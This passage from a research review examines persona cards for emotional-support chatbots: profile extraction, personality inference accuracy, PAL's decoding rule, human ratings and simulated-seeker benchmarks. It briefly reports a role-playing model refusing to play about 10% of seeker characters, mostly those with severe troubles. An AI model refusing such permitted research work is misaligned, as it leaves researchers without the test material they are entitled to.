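The same example shows that the answer key can overstate what the speaker said. The speaker says sushi is "one of the foods I like", but the assigned profile calls it their favourite food. Both extractors write "favorite" and score better for it. The completeness loss may make this worse, because it penalises the model for leaving out a profile sentence even if the speaker never mentioned that fact. A model trained this way could learn to fill gaps with likely guesses, which a persona card for a real person should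 avoid.

ESConv doesn't include users' true profiles, so Han and colleagues could test PESS there only through the replies it helped to produce. Three annotators compared replies in 32 conversations and preferred those based on PESS 52.1% of the time, against 34.4% for PAL. Better extraction may explain this preference, but the annotators didn't check whether the profiles were correct.

### Personality is harder

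Because there is no simple fact to check a personality score against, researchers usually correlate the model's scores with scores from a questionnaire the person has filled in. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Most studies use the Big Five traits, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

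*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) is the study closest to emotional support. It used interviews with 555 American adults from research on coping with events such as illness or stress at work, 518 of whom had complete questionnaires. No model's trait scores correlated above 0.25 with participants' own scores, and the highest correlation on individual questions was 0.27. The models also rated far too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious.

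Results from social media are similar. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* compared two models' scores with the self-reports of 1,214 Facebook users and found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2. Models do better when they can ask questions. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) had a chatbot lead people through a conversation designed to assess their personality, and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58.

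People who know someone well don't agree perfectly with that person's self-ratings either. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* looked at symptoms of mental illness rather than personality. Models that read short diaries had an average correlation of 0.42 with people's own reports, close to the 0.43 to 0.45 that earlier research found for people such as friends, relatives and clinicians. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) encourages psychologists to use language models more widely. University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* notes that this study didn't test the model against the judgements of friends or family, or check whether its results differed by age, gender or race.

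The type of text probably explains some of the disagreement. *From direct scoring to cue integration* argues that researchers can't treat diaries, interviews and social media posts as interchangeable, because each prompts people to reveal different things. It also warns that scores can correlate well and still be consistently too high or too low. A support conversation is mostly about one problem and may be short. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only about 100 words or word fragments of an interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With about 1,000, the highest was 0.22.

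### Two questionnaires, one description

The personality scores on Wu and colleagues' cards come from two questionnaires. The HEXACO inventory measures six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Wu and colleagues used a version with 60 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The Communication Styles Inventory measures six ways of talking, each of which earlier research on people had linked to a HEXACO trait. For example, extraverted people tend to be expressive, and agreeable people tend not to be verbally aggressive.

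Wu and colleagues had three models answer both questionnaires for the people on the cards, then checked whether the same links appeared. These are the correlations for the ESConv cards. A minus sign means one score tends to fall as the other rises.

| HEXACO trait and communication style | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and expressiveness | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
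| Conscientiousness and preciseness | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Agreeableness and verbal aggressiveness | −0.39 | −0.59 | −0.19 |
| Openness and questioningness | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Emotionality and emotionality | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Honesty-humility and impression manipulativeness | −0.18 | −0.37 | −0.13 |

All six correlations are in the expected direction for every model. For GPT-4o-mini, each communication style also correlates most strongly with the expected trait. But honesty-humility correlates more strongly with asking few questions (−0.27) than with its expected style, avoiding manipulation. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models can infer stable traits from personas.

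However, the test shows consistency, not accuracy. One model answered both questionnaires from the same description, so any mistake it made about the person affects both sets of scores. Suppose it reads about the lonely student and wrongly infers that the student is outgoing. It will probably give high answers to the questions about both extraversion and expressiveness, and the correlation will look just as good as if the student really were outgoing. None of the seekers filled in either questionnaire, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the models may make the results less accurate for real people.

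Models can be very consistent without being accurate. When Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini three times on the same interviews, its conscientiousness scores agreed perfectly, yet no model's scores for that trait had a correlation above 0.25 with people's own scores. Two measures of personality can also agree closely when no real person is involved. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* scored simulated people from descriptive words and from a HEXACO questionnaire, and the two conscientiousness scores had an absolute correlation of 0.93, much stronger than any the studies above found for real people.

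### More emotional and less outgoing

Wu and colleagues used the same questionnaires and found that their 1,000 generated characters became more emotional and less outgoing in the cards extracted from the generated conversations. This happened with all three models. The distributions of scores for honesty-humility, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness stayed similar.

Similar distributions don't show that each character kept the same score. If a careful character and a careless one swapped scores, the distribution wouldn't change. Still, the characters made some difference, since the extracted personalities were much more alike when Wu and colleagues generated conversations without assigning any.

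The change in emotionality and extraversion could be drift, meaning that the model stops following the persona and writes a generic sad support seeker instead. Wu and colleagues favour another explanation, that people with emotional problems come across as more emotional and less outgoing. This is plausible because emotionality in HEXACO includes anxiety and the need for comfort from others, which almost anyone who asks for emotional support will show. A fearless athlete with a serious injury may sound anxious without having become an anxious person.

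In that case, the conversation may be realistic, and the extractor may then mistake a bad week for a lasting trait. The diary study found that models could follow day-to-day changes in people's symptoms from text, so text does contain signs of temporary states. Wu and colleagues' experiment can't separate these explanations, because language models wrote the conversations, extracted the cards and answered the questionnaires. One way to test them would be to put the same characters in ordinary conversations, about holiday plans for example. If their original scores came back, the distress would be the likely cause, but if they stayed more emotional and less outgoing, drift would be more likely.

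The explanation also matters for cards about real people. The lonely student's card lists a score of 3.8 out of 5 for emotional communication. A chatbot that stored this score could keep treating the student as an emotional person long after they were back among friends.

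## How does a card change a chatbot's replies, and does it make them more personal and varied?

The simplest way to use a persona card is to paste it into the model's prompt. Cheng and colleagues built a chatbot that does this, called Hard Prompt, to compare with PAL. The model can still ignore the card. If the seeker is studying pharmacy, the reply may mention licences and exams, or it may only remark in general terms on how hard things must be.

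Yuan and colleagues also supply the user's profile as text, but they train their model, Kardia-R1, to write what it understands about the user, then its reasoning, then the emotion it recognises, and finally the reply. It learns this format from easier conversations. On harder ones, a second language model scores its output against written criteria, including consistency with the user's personality. A reply can meet that criterion and still be wrong for the user if the profile is wrong.

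### How PAL connects the card to the conversation

PAL goes further than pasting in two ways. First, it compares the card with the conversation. The model turns every word of both into a row of numbers that represents its meaning in context. These rows form two tables, *H_D* for the dialogue and *H_P* for the persona. The model then calculates

*Z* = softmax(*H_D* · *H_P*ᵀ) · *H_P*

The product in brackets gives a matching score for each dialogue word paired with each card word. Softmax turns each dialogue word's scores into shares that add up to 1. For example, if there were only two card words and a dialogue word scored 2 against one and 0 against the other, the shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. The model averages the card words' numbers, weighted by these shares, and adds the result to the dialogue word's own numbers. When a seeker talks about work, the card's line about studying pharmacy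 can therefore affect how the model represents the word "work".

The model also runs the calculation in the other direction to emphasise card lines that match the conversation. Finally, it combines the enriched dialogue, the enriched card and the original dialogue in proportions learned during training.

Cheng and colleagues write that this lets the model neglect incorrect or irrelevant card lines. That is plausible for irrelevant lines, but a matching score doesn't measure truth, so the false line "I am a plumber" would match a conversation about work very well. The shares also always add up to 1, and the proportions of the blend are the same for every conversation, so the model can't ignore a bad card completely.

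### How PAL favours words that fit the card

PAL's second addition affects the choice of each word. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking from the likely ones. PAL calculates these probabilities twice, with and without the card, and gives each word the following weight:

weight = P(with card) × [P(with card) / P(without card)]^α

The fraction measures how much more likely the card makes the word, and α sets how much that counts. Suppose PAL is replying to the pharmacy student and the next word could be "pharmacy", "work" or "boss". The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

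| Next word | P with card | P without card | Weight at α = 0 | Weight at α = 0.375 | Weight at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.091 | 0.137 |
| work | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| boss | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

The card makes "pharmacy" three times as likely, so the rule multiplies its weight by 3 to the power 0.75, or about 2.28, raising it from 0.06 to about 0.137. The card doesn't change the weight of "work", which stays at 0.10, so "pharmacy" is now more likely than "work". The program then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

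A false line on the card has the same effect as a true one. If the extractor wrongly writes "I am a plumber" and this raises the probability of "plumbing" from 0.02 to 0.06, the rule raises it further to 0.137.

Cheng and colleagues gave each support strategy its own α. It is 0.75 for suggestions, information, reassurance and restatement, 0.375 for the catch-all category, and 0 for questions, reflections of feelings and self-disclosure. At 0 the rule has no effect, though the model still reads the card. They turned the rule off for questions because they wanted the chatbot to keep asking open questions, and for self-disclosure because the supporter is supposed to talk about itself. These choices make sense if the card is right, but if it is wrong, the rule is strongest where the chatbot gives advice or repeats the seeker's own story back to them.

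In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a seeker has cheated on a girlfriend and says that her mother is now pursuing them. According to the extracted profile, the seeker cheated with the mother. The printed conversation doesn't establish that, although it omits some lines. With the decoding rule off, PAL tells the seeker to forgive "her". With the rule on, PAL suggests going to the mother and telling her about the shame. Cheng and colleagues label the second reply "Strong Empathy".

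In another example, friends are shaming a seeker for not giving more to charity, and the profile mentions low income during the pandemic. Hard Prompt suggests talking to the friends. PAL suggests explaining "your income situation" to them, which is more personal and probably more useful. But PAL's reply begins "If they are hurting you physically", though neither the seeker's situation nor the printed profile mentions violence.

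### What PAL gained, and from which part

Cheng and colleagues built PAL on a 90-million-parameter version of the chatbot Blenderbot, which is tiny compared with current models, so its results are now mostly of historical interest. The results still show what each mechanism contributed. Distinct-2 is the percentage of the replies' two-word sequences that are unique. The last column measures how close the replies are in meaning to the card.

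| Chatbot | Use of the card | Distinct-2 | Similarity to card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blenderbot trained on ESConv | None | 20.66 | 0.184 |
| Hard Prompt | Pasted in | 25.47 | 0.199 |
| PAL without the decoding rule | Attention | 25.56 | 0.229 |
| PAL | Attention and decoding rule | 30.27 | 0.244 |

Pasting in the card produced half of the rise in Distinct-2, a measure of how varied the wording is, and the decoding rule produced nearly all of the rest. Attention hardly affected Distinct-2 but produced half of the increase in similarity to the card. The replies therefore became more varied and closer to the card for partly different reasons.

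Neither number shows that the replies improved. The decoding rule favours words that fit the card, so the replies were bound to match it more closely, including any mistakes on it. Cheng and colleagues also chose the α values by trial and error, guided by automatic scores. They note that Distinct scores depend on reply length and report an adjusted version, which rose from 20.28 to 41.82. As they describe it, the adjusted score divides the number of unique sequences by the size of the model's vocabulary, which would favour any chatbot that writes more. They don't report reply lengths. In chatbot tests described in the next section, higher Distinct scores went with lower human ratings.

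Workers who chatted with both PAL and the version without a persona preferred PAL in 52% of comparisons and the other version in 16%. PAL did better on suggestions (54% to 32%) and comforting (50% to 32%), but slightly worse on exploring the seeker's problem (42% to 44%).

Every percentage in these results is an even number, which suggests 50 comparisons for each pair of chatbots. In that case, 52% to 16% means 26 wins to 8, which would rarely happen by chance. PAL also beat a version of itself without the decoding rule by 40% to 28%. Cheng and colleagues mark this difference as statistically significant, but with 50 comparisons it would be 20 wins to 14, which is not significant. They didn't ask people to compare PAL with Hard Prompt, so the ratings don't show whether PAL's added components work better than pasting in the card.

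Cheng and colleagues also looked for a link between personal replies and good support in ESConv itself. Seekers tended to give higher empathy scores and report a larger drop in distress when the human supporter's messages were closer to their profile. Mentioning personal details may well have helped, but a seeker who is at ease with a supporter probably also reveals more, which would give the supporter more to mention and the extractor more to record.

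### What personality scores did to the supporter

Wu and colleagues tested a different part of the card, the seeker's personality and communication scores. They gave a model an ESConv conversation and had it write a follow-up set three days later, once with the scores and once without. The two prompts were essentially the same, except that one added the scores and an instruction to use them to guide the supporter. Wu and colleagues describe this as a comparison of conversations with and without personas, but the model could read the whole earlier conversation in both cases. In the lonely student's case, that conversation included the lockdown, the roommate and the painting. The experiment therefore tests the least reliable entries on the card and doesn't show what the age, occupation or description would add.

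The scores did change the supporter's behaviour. Each entry below gives the share of a strategy without scores, then with them.

| Strategy | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.5% → 27.2% | 27.3% → 33.1% | 12.3% → 12.7% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 10.6% → 3.6% | 1.0% → 0.7% | 7.6% → 6.5% |
| Reflection of feelings | 11.3% → 11.8% | 18.2% → 21.2% | 18.1% → 18.4% |
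| Self-disclosure | 10.6% → 2.6% | 14.0% → 2.2% | 9.9% → 7.7% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 21.1% → 29.7% | 17.4% → 19.3% | 18.9% → 21.4% |
| Providing suggestions | 14.3% → 16.9% | 15.4% → 19.0% | 13.4% → 13.3% |
| Information | 4.9% → 0.8% | 6.8% → 4.5% | 4.3% → 2.5% |
| Others | 10.9% → 8.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 15.6% → 17.4% |

With GPT-4o-mini, questions rose from 16% to 27% of the supporter's strategies, and self-disclosure fell from 11% to 3%. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed in the same direction, and Llama 3.1 8B changed much less. Less self-disclosure is probably an improvement, since a chatbot has no experiences of its own to share.

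It is much less clear that the supporter adapted to each seeker. The results are averages over all the conversations, and Wu and colleagues don't report whether outgoing seekers got a different mix from shy ones. If everyone got more questions, the style changed but the support didn't become more personal. A third version, with another seeker's scores, would have helped to separate a general change in style from personalisation. The same model also wrote the seeker's lines, so the supporter may partly have been reacting to a seeker who talked differently.

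Wu and colleagues also tried the personality scores and the communication scores separately, and got almost the same mix of strategies from each. However, their figures for communication scores alone match those in their main comparison to two decimal places for all eight strategies. Either the main comparison used only the communication scores, or someone copied one set of figures in place of the other.

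### A near tie among human raters

Ten students then compared 50 randomly chosen pairs of conversations, each with one version written with scores and one without. "Wins" are judgements in favour of the version with scores.

| Quality | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| Consistency | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| Comforting | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Identifying the problem | 37% | 30% | 33% |
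| Overall | 39% | 27% | 34% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the version with scores did better on everything except consistency, where they call the two similar. The overall result is too close to support that conclusion. If all ten students judged all 50 pairs, there were 500 ratings, with 195 wins, 170 losses and 135 ties. If the students had no real preference, we would expect about 182.5 wins among the 365 ratings that weren't ties, with a standard deviation of 9.6. The 195 wins are only 1.3 standard deviations above that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

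Wu and colleagues don't state how many ratings they collected. It can't have been one per pair, because no whole number out of 50 gives 39%. Even 500 ratings would carry less information than 500 independent ones, since several students would have judged the same pair. A gap of five percentage points would need about 1,100 independent ratings to pass the usual test of significance. With 500, only the difference in consistency would pass, and Wu and colleagues set that one aside.

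They attribute the preference for the version with scores to its tactful use of questions to offer advice. In the student's follow-up conversation, for example, the supporter asks, "Have you considered setting up regular video calls", and the student answers that the Zoom party has already happened. The question is gentler than an instruction, but it isn't noticeably better suited to the student.

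### Three things that researchers call diversity

Researchers use "diversity" for at least three things: whether the people seeking support in a collection of conversations differ from one another, whether the wording of replies varies, and whether people with different needs get different kinds of support. A chatbot could tell fifty very different people to phone a friend, wording it differently each time, and do well on the first two while giving everyone the same help.

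Wu and colleagues found that simulated seekers with assigned characters were spread over a wider area on a two-dimensional map of personality scores than seekers without them. This is useful for anyone who wants a varied set of simulated seekers, but this evidence doesn't show that the supporter said anything different to them.

More varied answers aren't necessarily more human either. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and compared their answers to a personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 real people. To measure coverage, they drew a neighbourhood around each real person's answers and counted how many neighbourhoods contained at least one simulated person. The best model covered 80% of the neighbourhoods and the worst 6%. Adding more personas barely increased coverage.

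Xiao and colleagues also found that models can make personas more varied by exaggerating their traits. In the models that followed the personas most faithfully, those assigned high and low levels of a trait were more than six standard deviations apart. Psychologists call a difference of two standard deviations between groups of people "huge". A two-dimensional map of personality scores like Wu and colleagues' would look impressively wide for a model that exaggerates this much.

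### Does a more detailed card add anything?

Giving a model any persona can greatly change what it writes. *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (2026) describes a pilot study of ten simulated fans chatting during an online concert. Without personas, each fan posted about 32 messages, one at every opportunity, and the chat filled with duplicates. With personas, Distinct-2, a measure of variety in wording, rose sharply, the cascades of duplicates stopped, and individual fans posted between 9 and 32 messages.

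Extra detail seems to matter much less. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) had two models respond to 100 creative writing prompts. The models wrote without a persona, with a detailed one (such as a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers), or with only its first few words ("a PR manager"). In some versions, the researchers also told the models not to write more than a human writer had.

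One measure of variety is the compression ratio, which is how far a computer can compress the text. Repetitive text compresses more, so a lower ratio means more varied wording.

| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, length limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Short persona, length limit | 2.51 | 2.24 |
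| Detailed persona, length limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |

The human writers scored 2.51. For Llama, the length limit reduced repetition about three times as much as a persona did, and for DeepSeek the two had similar effects. This is a reason for caution about PAL's Distinct scores, which Cheng and colleagues report without reply lengths. The detailed personas were at best slightly better than the short ones, and Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that the extra detail makes no meaningful difference. They also measured how often long phrases recur across texts, and by that measure Llama without a length limit became more repetitive with a persona.

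Kambhatla and colleagues measured mostly wording, whereas Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, looked at content. Seven models played 20 people, described at different levels of detail, and answered 100 questions on subjects such as religion and gender politics. Yao had another model split the answers into single opinions, then measured how much the opinions differed in meaning.

On most of the models, a one-sentence occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't reliably help, and on three of the seven models it made the opinions less varied. Education, income, marital status, religion and politics added almost nothing. A 150-word life story helped a little. When people compared 42 pairs of answers, they judged the occupation-only answer broader in 38.1% of pairs and the one with added demographics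 broader in 28.6%, though this difference could be due to chance.

Yao suggests that occupation alone leaves a model free to draw on many associations, whereas a list of demographic details may lead it to a stereotype. The experiment can't confirm this, because it added several details at once. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, which measured the distance between a model's internal representations of different personas. In one model, the average distance fell from 14.38 for personas with only an age and a gender to below 6 for the richest descriptions. In marketing tasks, personas with just age and gender also predicted people's behaviour more accurately (61.8%) than detailed customer profiles written by a model (52.7%) or by experts (50.7%).

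For varied simulated seekers, Yao's advice is to use more personas instead of longer ones. When Yao split the 20 people into groups of five, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another. This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that more personas don't close the gap with real people, because new personas can keep adding opinions and still miss whole areas of human variety. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that choosing personas for their differences helps, as long as they are still relevant to the task.

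In all these experiments, as in PERSONA-CHAT, the model speaks as the person on the card, whereas a support chatbot speaks to that person. A model comforting a teacher has to work out which facts about the teacher matter to its advice. A detail that adds nothing to an opinion survey, such as a roommate who is always out, could be what a supporter needs. Although the findings are good evidence about generated seekers, they are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot's replies.

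### Do people with different problems get different help?

Even without cards, people often rate language models' supportive replies highly, and the replies tend to follow a pattern. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared replies by models and people to Reddit posts asking for support. They labelled each phrase with one of ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing or giving advice. In their first study, with 101 posts, a typical model reply began by paraphrasing the post and validating the feelings, then gave advice and information. This opening pattern matched 88% to 92% of the models' replies and 61% of those by people with a background in psychology.

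The models used about as many different tactics in each reply as the human writers, between five and six. But they used nearly the same tactics every time, which someone reading a single reply couldn't tell. They rarely asked a question and never offered a personal experience. Readers still gave the models' replies a higher average empathy rating, between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies.

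*HEART* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations. Its models relied on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while human supporters spread their replies more evenly over 15 strategies.

*Empathy on Demand* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that, for people who had experienced verbal harassment, models suggested more diverse and more active ways of coping than human supporters did. Participants rated the models' replies 5.22 for how well they pointed towards action, and human experts' replies 3.61. Both findings can be true, because a model may list several ways to cope where a human supporter offers one, and then give almost the same list to the next person.

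None of these three studies gave the models a persona card, but the strategy shares in Wu and colleagues' experiment give some idea of what part of a card might do. The formula 1 / Σ*pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is the share of strategy *i*, summarises how varied a mix of strategies is. It equals 8 if the supporter uses all eight strategies equally and 1 if they use only one. The crowdworkers in ESConv score about 6.7.

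| Model | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 6.5 |

By this measure, personality scores made the help less varied with all three models. With GPT-4o-mini, questions and reassurance together grew from 38% to 57% of the supporter's strategies. A narrower mix could still be better, and extra questions might correct the habit that Gueorguieva and colleagues describe. These totals could also hide differences between seekers, but they don't support the idea that adding personality scores to a card leads to more varied help.

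### Trials with people

The best test would be to give people who want support the same chatbot with and without a card, and see who feels better. The trials so far have tested related kinds of personalisation.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial with a chatbot. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics. The researchers randomly chose which participants' chatbots could use their earlier conversations. Access to these conversations had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot.

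This trial was large enough to find fairly small effects. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots that tried to build a relationship with ones that avoided it, and found a difference of 7.4 points out of 100, give or take about 2, in how engaging people found them. A large average benefit from remembering the user is therefore unlikely in this setting. But the model had a chat history rather than a persona card, so it had to find the useful details itself. The average also includes people discussing government policy, for whom personal details may not matter much.

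*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) tested the use of personality traits in messages that encourage exercise. Ninety people rated messages that a model had written with or without information about their traits. Including the traits made no difference to ratings of individual messages. People who saw more messages based on their traits did have different overall impressions of the system, but this was an association, not the result of a randomised comparison of whole systems.

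Evidence from mental health care is limited. *A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs*, which covers internet-based treatments for mental disorders, found no study that compared personalised with standard communication. It did find a trial where people with depression read a success story about someone of their own age group and gender, with the same symptoms and reason for seeking treatment. Matching the story to the reader didn't improve their results or make them more likely to stick with the treatment.

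The clearest benefit comes from a website trial reported in *Personalization Strategies for Increasing Engagement With Digital Mental Health Resources* (Rouvere, Griffith Fillipo and colleagues, 2025). Visitors to the site of the charity Mental Health America can take a depression test. Before seeing their results, 38,490 visitors submitted an optional basic demographic survey. Some then saw links chosen for their age group and for whether they were LGBTQ+, and others saw the most popular links. The tailored links reduced the odds of leaving without clicking anything by 10%. The trial measured clicks, so it doesn't show whether anyone felt better. *Engagement-Supportive Mechanisms in Stress-Focused Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a review of 32 studies, cites this trial when it concludes that personalisation doesn't improve engagement uniformly.

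Rouvere and colleagues used only details that visitors had chosen to give, and they measured how many visitors left when asked for more. Some visitors got two extra questions, about what they wanted to do next and whether they felt they needed to do something about their mental health. Of these visitors, 27.5% left at the survey, against 25% of those who got only the demographic questions. Tailoring the page to the extra answers didn't significantly reduce the odds of leaving it. The two extra questions drove away only one visitor in forty on this site, although Cheng and colleagues considered it impractical to ask users about themselves in advance.

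## Can simulated seekers built from cards stand in for people when a chatbot is tested?

An automated test of a support chatbot has four parts: a persona card, a simulated seeker, the chatbot under test and a judge. The simulated seeker is a language model that reads the card and opens the conversation as the person described. The chatbot replies without seeing the card. They take turns until they reach a set limit or the seeker leaves, and then the judge, a person or another model, scores the transcript. The developer repeats the test with other cards and other chatbots.

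With the lonely student's card, every chatbot would talk to the same simulated student with the same roommate. Human volunteers can't be that consistent, because people tell their story differently the second time. But the scores are useful only if the simulated student reacts to good and bad support roughly as a real student would, and if the judge rewards what the student would value.

### A model trained to play seekers

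Zhao and colleagues built ESC-Eval around the 655 high-quality cards they had extracted from existing conversations and posts. They first tried general-purpose models as seekers. GPT-4 wrote too formally, and the distress it portrayed tended to disappear after two or three exchanges. Characters played by Baichuan-NPC, a Chinese role-playing model, also cheered up too quickly. The model refused to play about 10% of the characters, more often those with severe troubles, whom bad support could hurt most.

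They therefore trained their own seeker, ESC-Role, from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The roughly 14,000 training examples combined general role-playing material with 3,390 support conversations, each paired with a card. Human raters gave ESC-Role 9.1 out of 10 for human-likeness in English, while GPT-4 scored no higher than 8.5 with any of four prompts. Raters also found it hard to tell ESC-Role's conversations from the originals. However, the support conversations came from ESConv, ExTES and Smile, and ChatGPT wrote the last two, so ESC-Role learned how distressed people talk partly from another model's imitation of them.

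Zhao and colleagues had ESC-Role, the simulated seeker, hold five-turn conversations with 14 chatbots. They used 331 English cards with all 14 and 324 Chinese cards with 12 of them, for a total of 8,522 conversations. People still did the judging, rating each conversation on seven qualities, for 59,654 ratings in all. Ten people spent two weeks scoring, and five others spent two more weeks checking the scores.

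Chatbots trained for emotional support scored highest in both languages. The table shows the top scorers alongside ChatGPT and GPT-4, with scores out of 100. The last column is recalculated from the published scores.

| Chatbot | Language | Human-likeness | Average of all seven qualities | Average without human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCounselor | English | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| ChatGPT | English | 37.1 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
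| GPT-4 | English | 36.4 | 63.8 | 68.3 |
| EmoLLM | Chinese | 68.7 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| ChatGPT | Chinese | 32.8 | 61.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4 | Chinese | 28.0 | 59.0 | 64.1 |

EmoLLM has a solid lead in Chinese. In English, ChatCounselor won only because raters marked ChatGPT and GPT-4 down for sounding like machines. The two models often sounded that way because they answered in lists. Whether this should decide the result depends on how much machine-like replies bother the people who use the chatbot.

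### Would people who had chatted agree?

To check ESC-Eval, Zhao and colleagues had people play the seekers from 20 ESConv cases in conversations with five chatbots, then rate the chatbots. They compared these ratings with ESC-Eval's scores and with automatic measures of the chatbots' wording.

| Measure | Correlation with people's average rating |
|---|---|
| ESC-Eval, average of all qualities | 0.46 |
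| ESC-Eval, suggestions only | 0.55 |
| ESC-Eval, human-likeness only | −0.30 |
| Distinct-1 (variety of single words) | −0.70 |
| Distinct-2 (variety of word pairs) | −0.73 |

Ranking the conversations from least to most varied wording would have predicted people's ratings better than ESC-Eval did, because varied wording had a strong negative correlation with those ratings. Zhao and colleagues discount the measures of wording because the correlation is negative, and conclude that ESC-Eval agrees with people best.

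Reply length probably explains much of this. Longer replies repeat more words, which lowers Distinct, and they have room for more suggestions. Distinct-1 correlated at about −0.80 with people's ratings of the suggestions. Zhao and colleagues point out that people who act out distress may not feel it, and so may care more about targeted advice. For empathy, ESC-Eval's correlation with people's ratings was only 0.09.

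The check is also small. Even if it produced 100 independent conversations, the true correlation could be from about 0.29 to 0.60. The correlation for human-likeness was negative, meaning that the people who had chatted tended to prefer the chatbots that ESC-Eval's raters found less human. This is awkward because human-likeness is the quality that put ChatCounselor ahead in English.

Zhao and colleagues then used their ratings to train an automatic judge, ESC-RANK. On conversations held back from training, it gave the same score as the human rater about 71% of the time, compared with 32% to 36% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did worst on human-likeness and the overall rating, where it matched the human score in at most about 3% of cases. This was apparently because it rated text like its own too highly. ESC-RANK's test conversations came from the same 14 chatbots as its training data, so it could be less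 accurate on a new chatbot.

### Two chatbots, one seeker

Madani and Srihari (2025), in *ESC-Judge*, automated every step. Their program picks a problem at random from a list that includes eviction and missed promotions. A model adds an age, gender, family status and job that fit the problem, and then adds some important life events. The program also picks traits at random, such as how much the person trusts a helper, and a final step removes contradictions.

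GPT-4o plays the finished character in separate conversations with two chatbots, each lasting at most 20 turns. Another model, o1-mini, reads both transcripts and picks the better one on each of nine skills. It does this twice, with the transcripts in opposite order, and if its choice changes, the result is a tie. A win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. The chatbot whose average is above ½ wins.

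That rule has no margin for error, so a chatbot that averages 0.51 over the 25 characters gets the same win as one that averages 0.90. The main experiment used three models, each with and without instructions based on Clara Hill's account of helping skills, and the versions with instructions did better. This is unsurprising, since the nine skills also come from Hill's book and the instructions in effect told the models how they would be scored. The result does show that o1-mini can detect whether a chatbot is following Hill's account.

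A chatbot's score depends partly on the marking scheme. Liu and colleagues left out Hill's insight stage because they considered it too risky for untrained helpers. ESC-Judge restores that stage and gives chatbots credit for gently challenging the seeker.

Madani and Srihari report that their judge agreed with PhD-level annotators on 83% to 86% of decisions, depending on the stage. This is good evidence that a model can apply a written rubric to a transcript, but not that the character in the transcript behaved like a person.

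### Can a simulated user judge personal fit?

*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simulated user should do the judging, because an outside judge who reads the transcript may not know what the seeker wanted. In its example, two people have each given a presentation that went badly, and a chatbot tells both not to be too hard on themselves. A perfectionist may feel that the chatbot has dismissed their standards, while a more easygoing person may feel encouraged.

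Real people filled in questionnaires, which language models then expanded into the 100 Chinese profiles. Each profile covers the person's age, gender, job, personality, hobbies, way of speaking, problem and what they want from the conversation. It also includes a script of how the person would react to different kinds of response.

Three copies of the simulated user then take different roles. After each reply, the "thinker" writes down what the user makes of it, how they feel and what they want next. The "talker" turns this into a message. When the conversation ends, the "evaluator" reads it and the thinker's notes, then gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of ten qualities. GPT-4o runs the thinker and talker, and Qwen3-235B runs the evaluator. In 50 comparisons, human judges preferred the full simulation to one given only basic demographic details and the problem 64% of the time. A card like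 the lonely student's may therefore have too little detail to produce a convincing seeker.

Ye and colleagues also ran the most realistic human check of any of these tests. Fifty people discussed their own problems with five chatbots and rated the chatbots, producing 183 usable conversations. The evaluator then rated the same conversations. The table shows how well its ratings correlated with the participants' when it had only the transcript, and when it also had more information about the user.

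| Quality | Transcript only | With profile | With profile and simulated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
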